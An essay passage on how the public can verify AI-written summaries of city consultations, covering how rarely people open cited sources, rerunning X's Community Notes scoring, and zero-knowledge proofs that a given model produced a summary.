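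In everyday use, people rarely open the sources that AI answers cite. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. When Google showed an AI-written overview, people clicked one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. The researchers counted only the first three sources, so the true figure may be slightly higher. Most of these people were probably looking for a quick answer rather than trying to verify one.

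But people also seldom open sources when asked to judge accuracy. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to assess answers from nine AI systems. The students clicked on only about 12% of ChatGPT's references, which attracted the most attention, yet they were satisfied with most of the answers. The study was very small, but an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), points to the same danger, since seeing sources beside an AI system's answers made people more confident in their own responses.

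Low checking rates matter less for a summary that many people read, because any reader can check any link. Suppose 2,000 people read a city's summary and each opens 1% of its links at random. On average, 20 of them will open any particular link, so someone who could expose a false citation is likely to see it. With only 100 readers, there is a 37% chance that nobody opens it. When a resident types a question into a tool like VoicesView, she may be the only person who sees the answer. Cities should therefore publish one fixed summary for people to check, even if they also offer a chatbot.

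### What rerunning Community Notes can show

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, shows that outsiders can recheck a calculation more complicated than a sum. Users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. X publishes the ratings and the scoring code, so a programmer can run the code and see whether it selects the same notes.

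The system looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. In simplified form, it predicts each rating as

average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings. It infers the viewpoints from patterns of agreement, without asking anyone about their politics. A note appears publicly if its helpfulness value is high enough.

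Suppose 150 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning users rate two notes. On the left, 96% find the first note helpful, as do 12% on the right, which makes 75% of all raters. For the second note, the figure is 70% in each group. A simple majority vote would favour the first note, but the formula attributes much of that note's support to viewpoint and gives the second note a higher helpfulness value.

A successful rerun shows that the published rules and ratings produce the published result. If an employee had secretly promoted a note, the rerun would probably expose it. But a successful rerun doesn't show that X published every rating, that each rater is a separate person, or that the selected notes are true. Most users can't run the code, so they depend on programmers to do it and report any mismatch.

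Consultations could use the same approach for part of a summary. An AI system could draft 50 candidate sentences, contributors could rate them, and a published formula could select those with support from both sides. Outsiders could then recheck the selection. X divided the work similarly in 2025, when it began letting AI systems write notes but left the ratings to people. As in any vote on AI-written drafts, contributors to a consultation should also be able to add their own sentences.

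### A proof that a model wrote the text

Cryptographers can go further and prove that a particular AI model produced a particular text. The model's owner publishes a hash commitment to its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The city commits to the comments and the instructions. The software then produces the summary together with a zero-knowledge proof, the kind election trustees use to show that they decrypted a total correctly. Anyone can confirm, without seeing the weights, that this model produced this text from these inputs.

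Such a proof could prevent staff from secretly rewriting the summary, removing comments from the input, or substituting a cheaper model. But it shows only that the calculation was done correctly. In an election, a correct calculation gives the right total for the recorded votes, because the total is defined as their sum. There is no such definition of a faithful summary. If a model tends to leave out critics, its summary can omit them and the proof will still be valid.

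The instructions can also distort the result. If staff told the model to "emphasize areas of support", the proof would confirm that the model received that instruction, but the public would learn of it only if the city published the wording.

Staff could also choose among several honest runs. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same comments can lead to different summaries. Suppose one summary in 20 would omit the complaints about rents. If staff ran the model 50 times, they would have a 92% chance of getting at least one such summary, which they could publish with a genuine proof. To prevent this, the city could commit to the comments and instructions, then roll dice in public to set the model's random choices.

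Proofs for large models also require far more computing than running the models. If the weights are public, outsiders can instead try to rerun the model with the same settings, although small differences between computers can change the wording of its output.

Such cryptographic proofs may be most useful for showing that a summary came from the same model that was tested earlier. Independent tests like those Weinberg proposed are relevant only if the city uses the tool that the testers examined.
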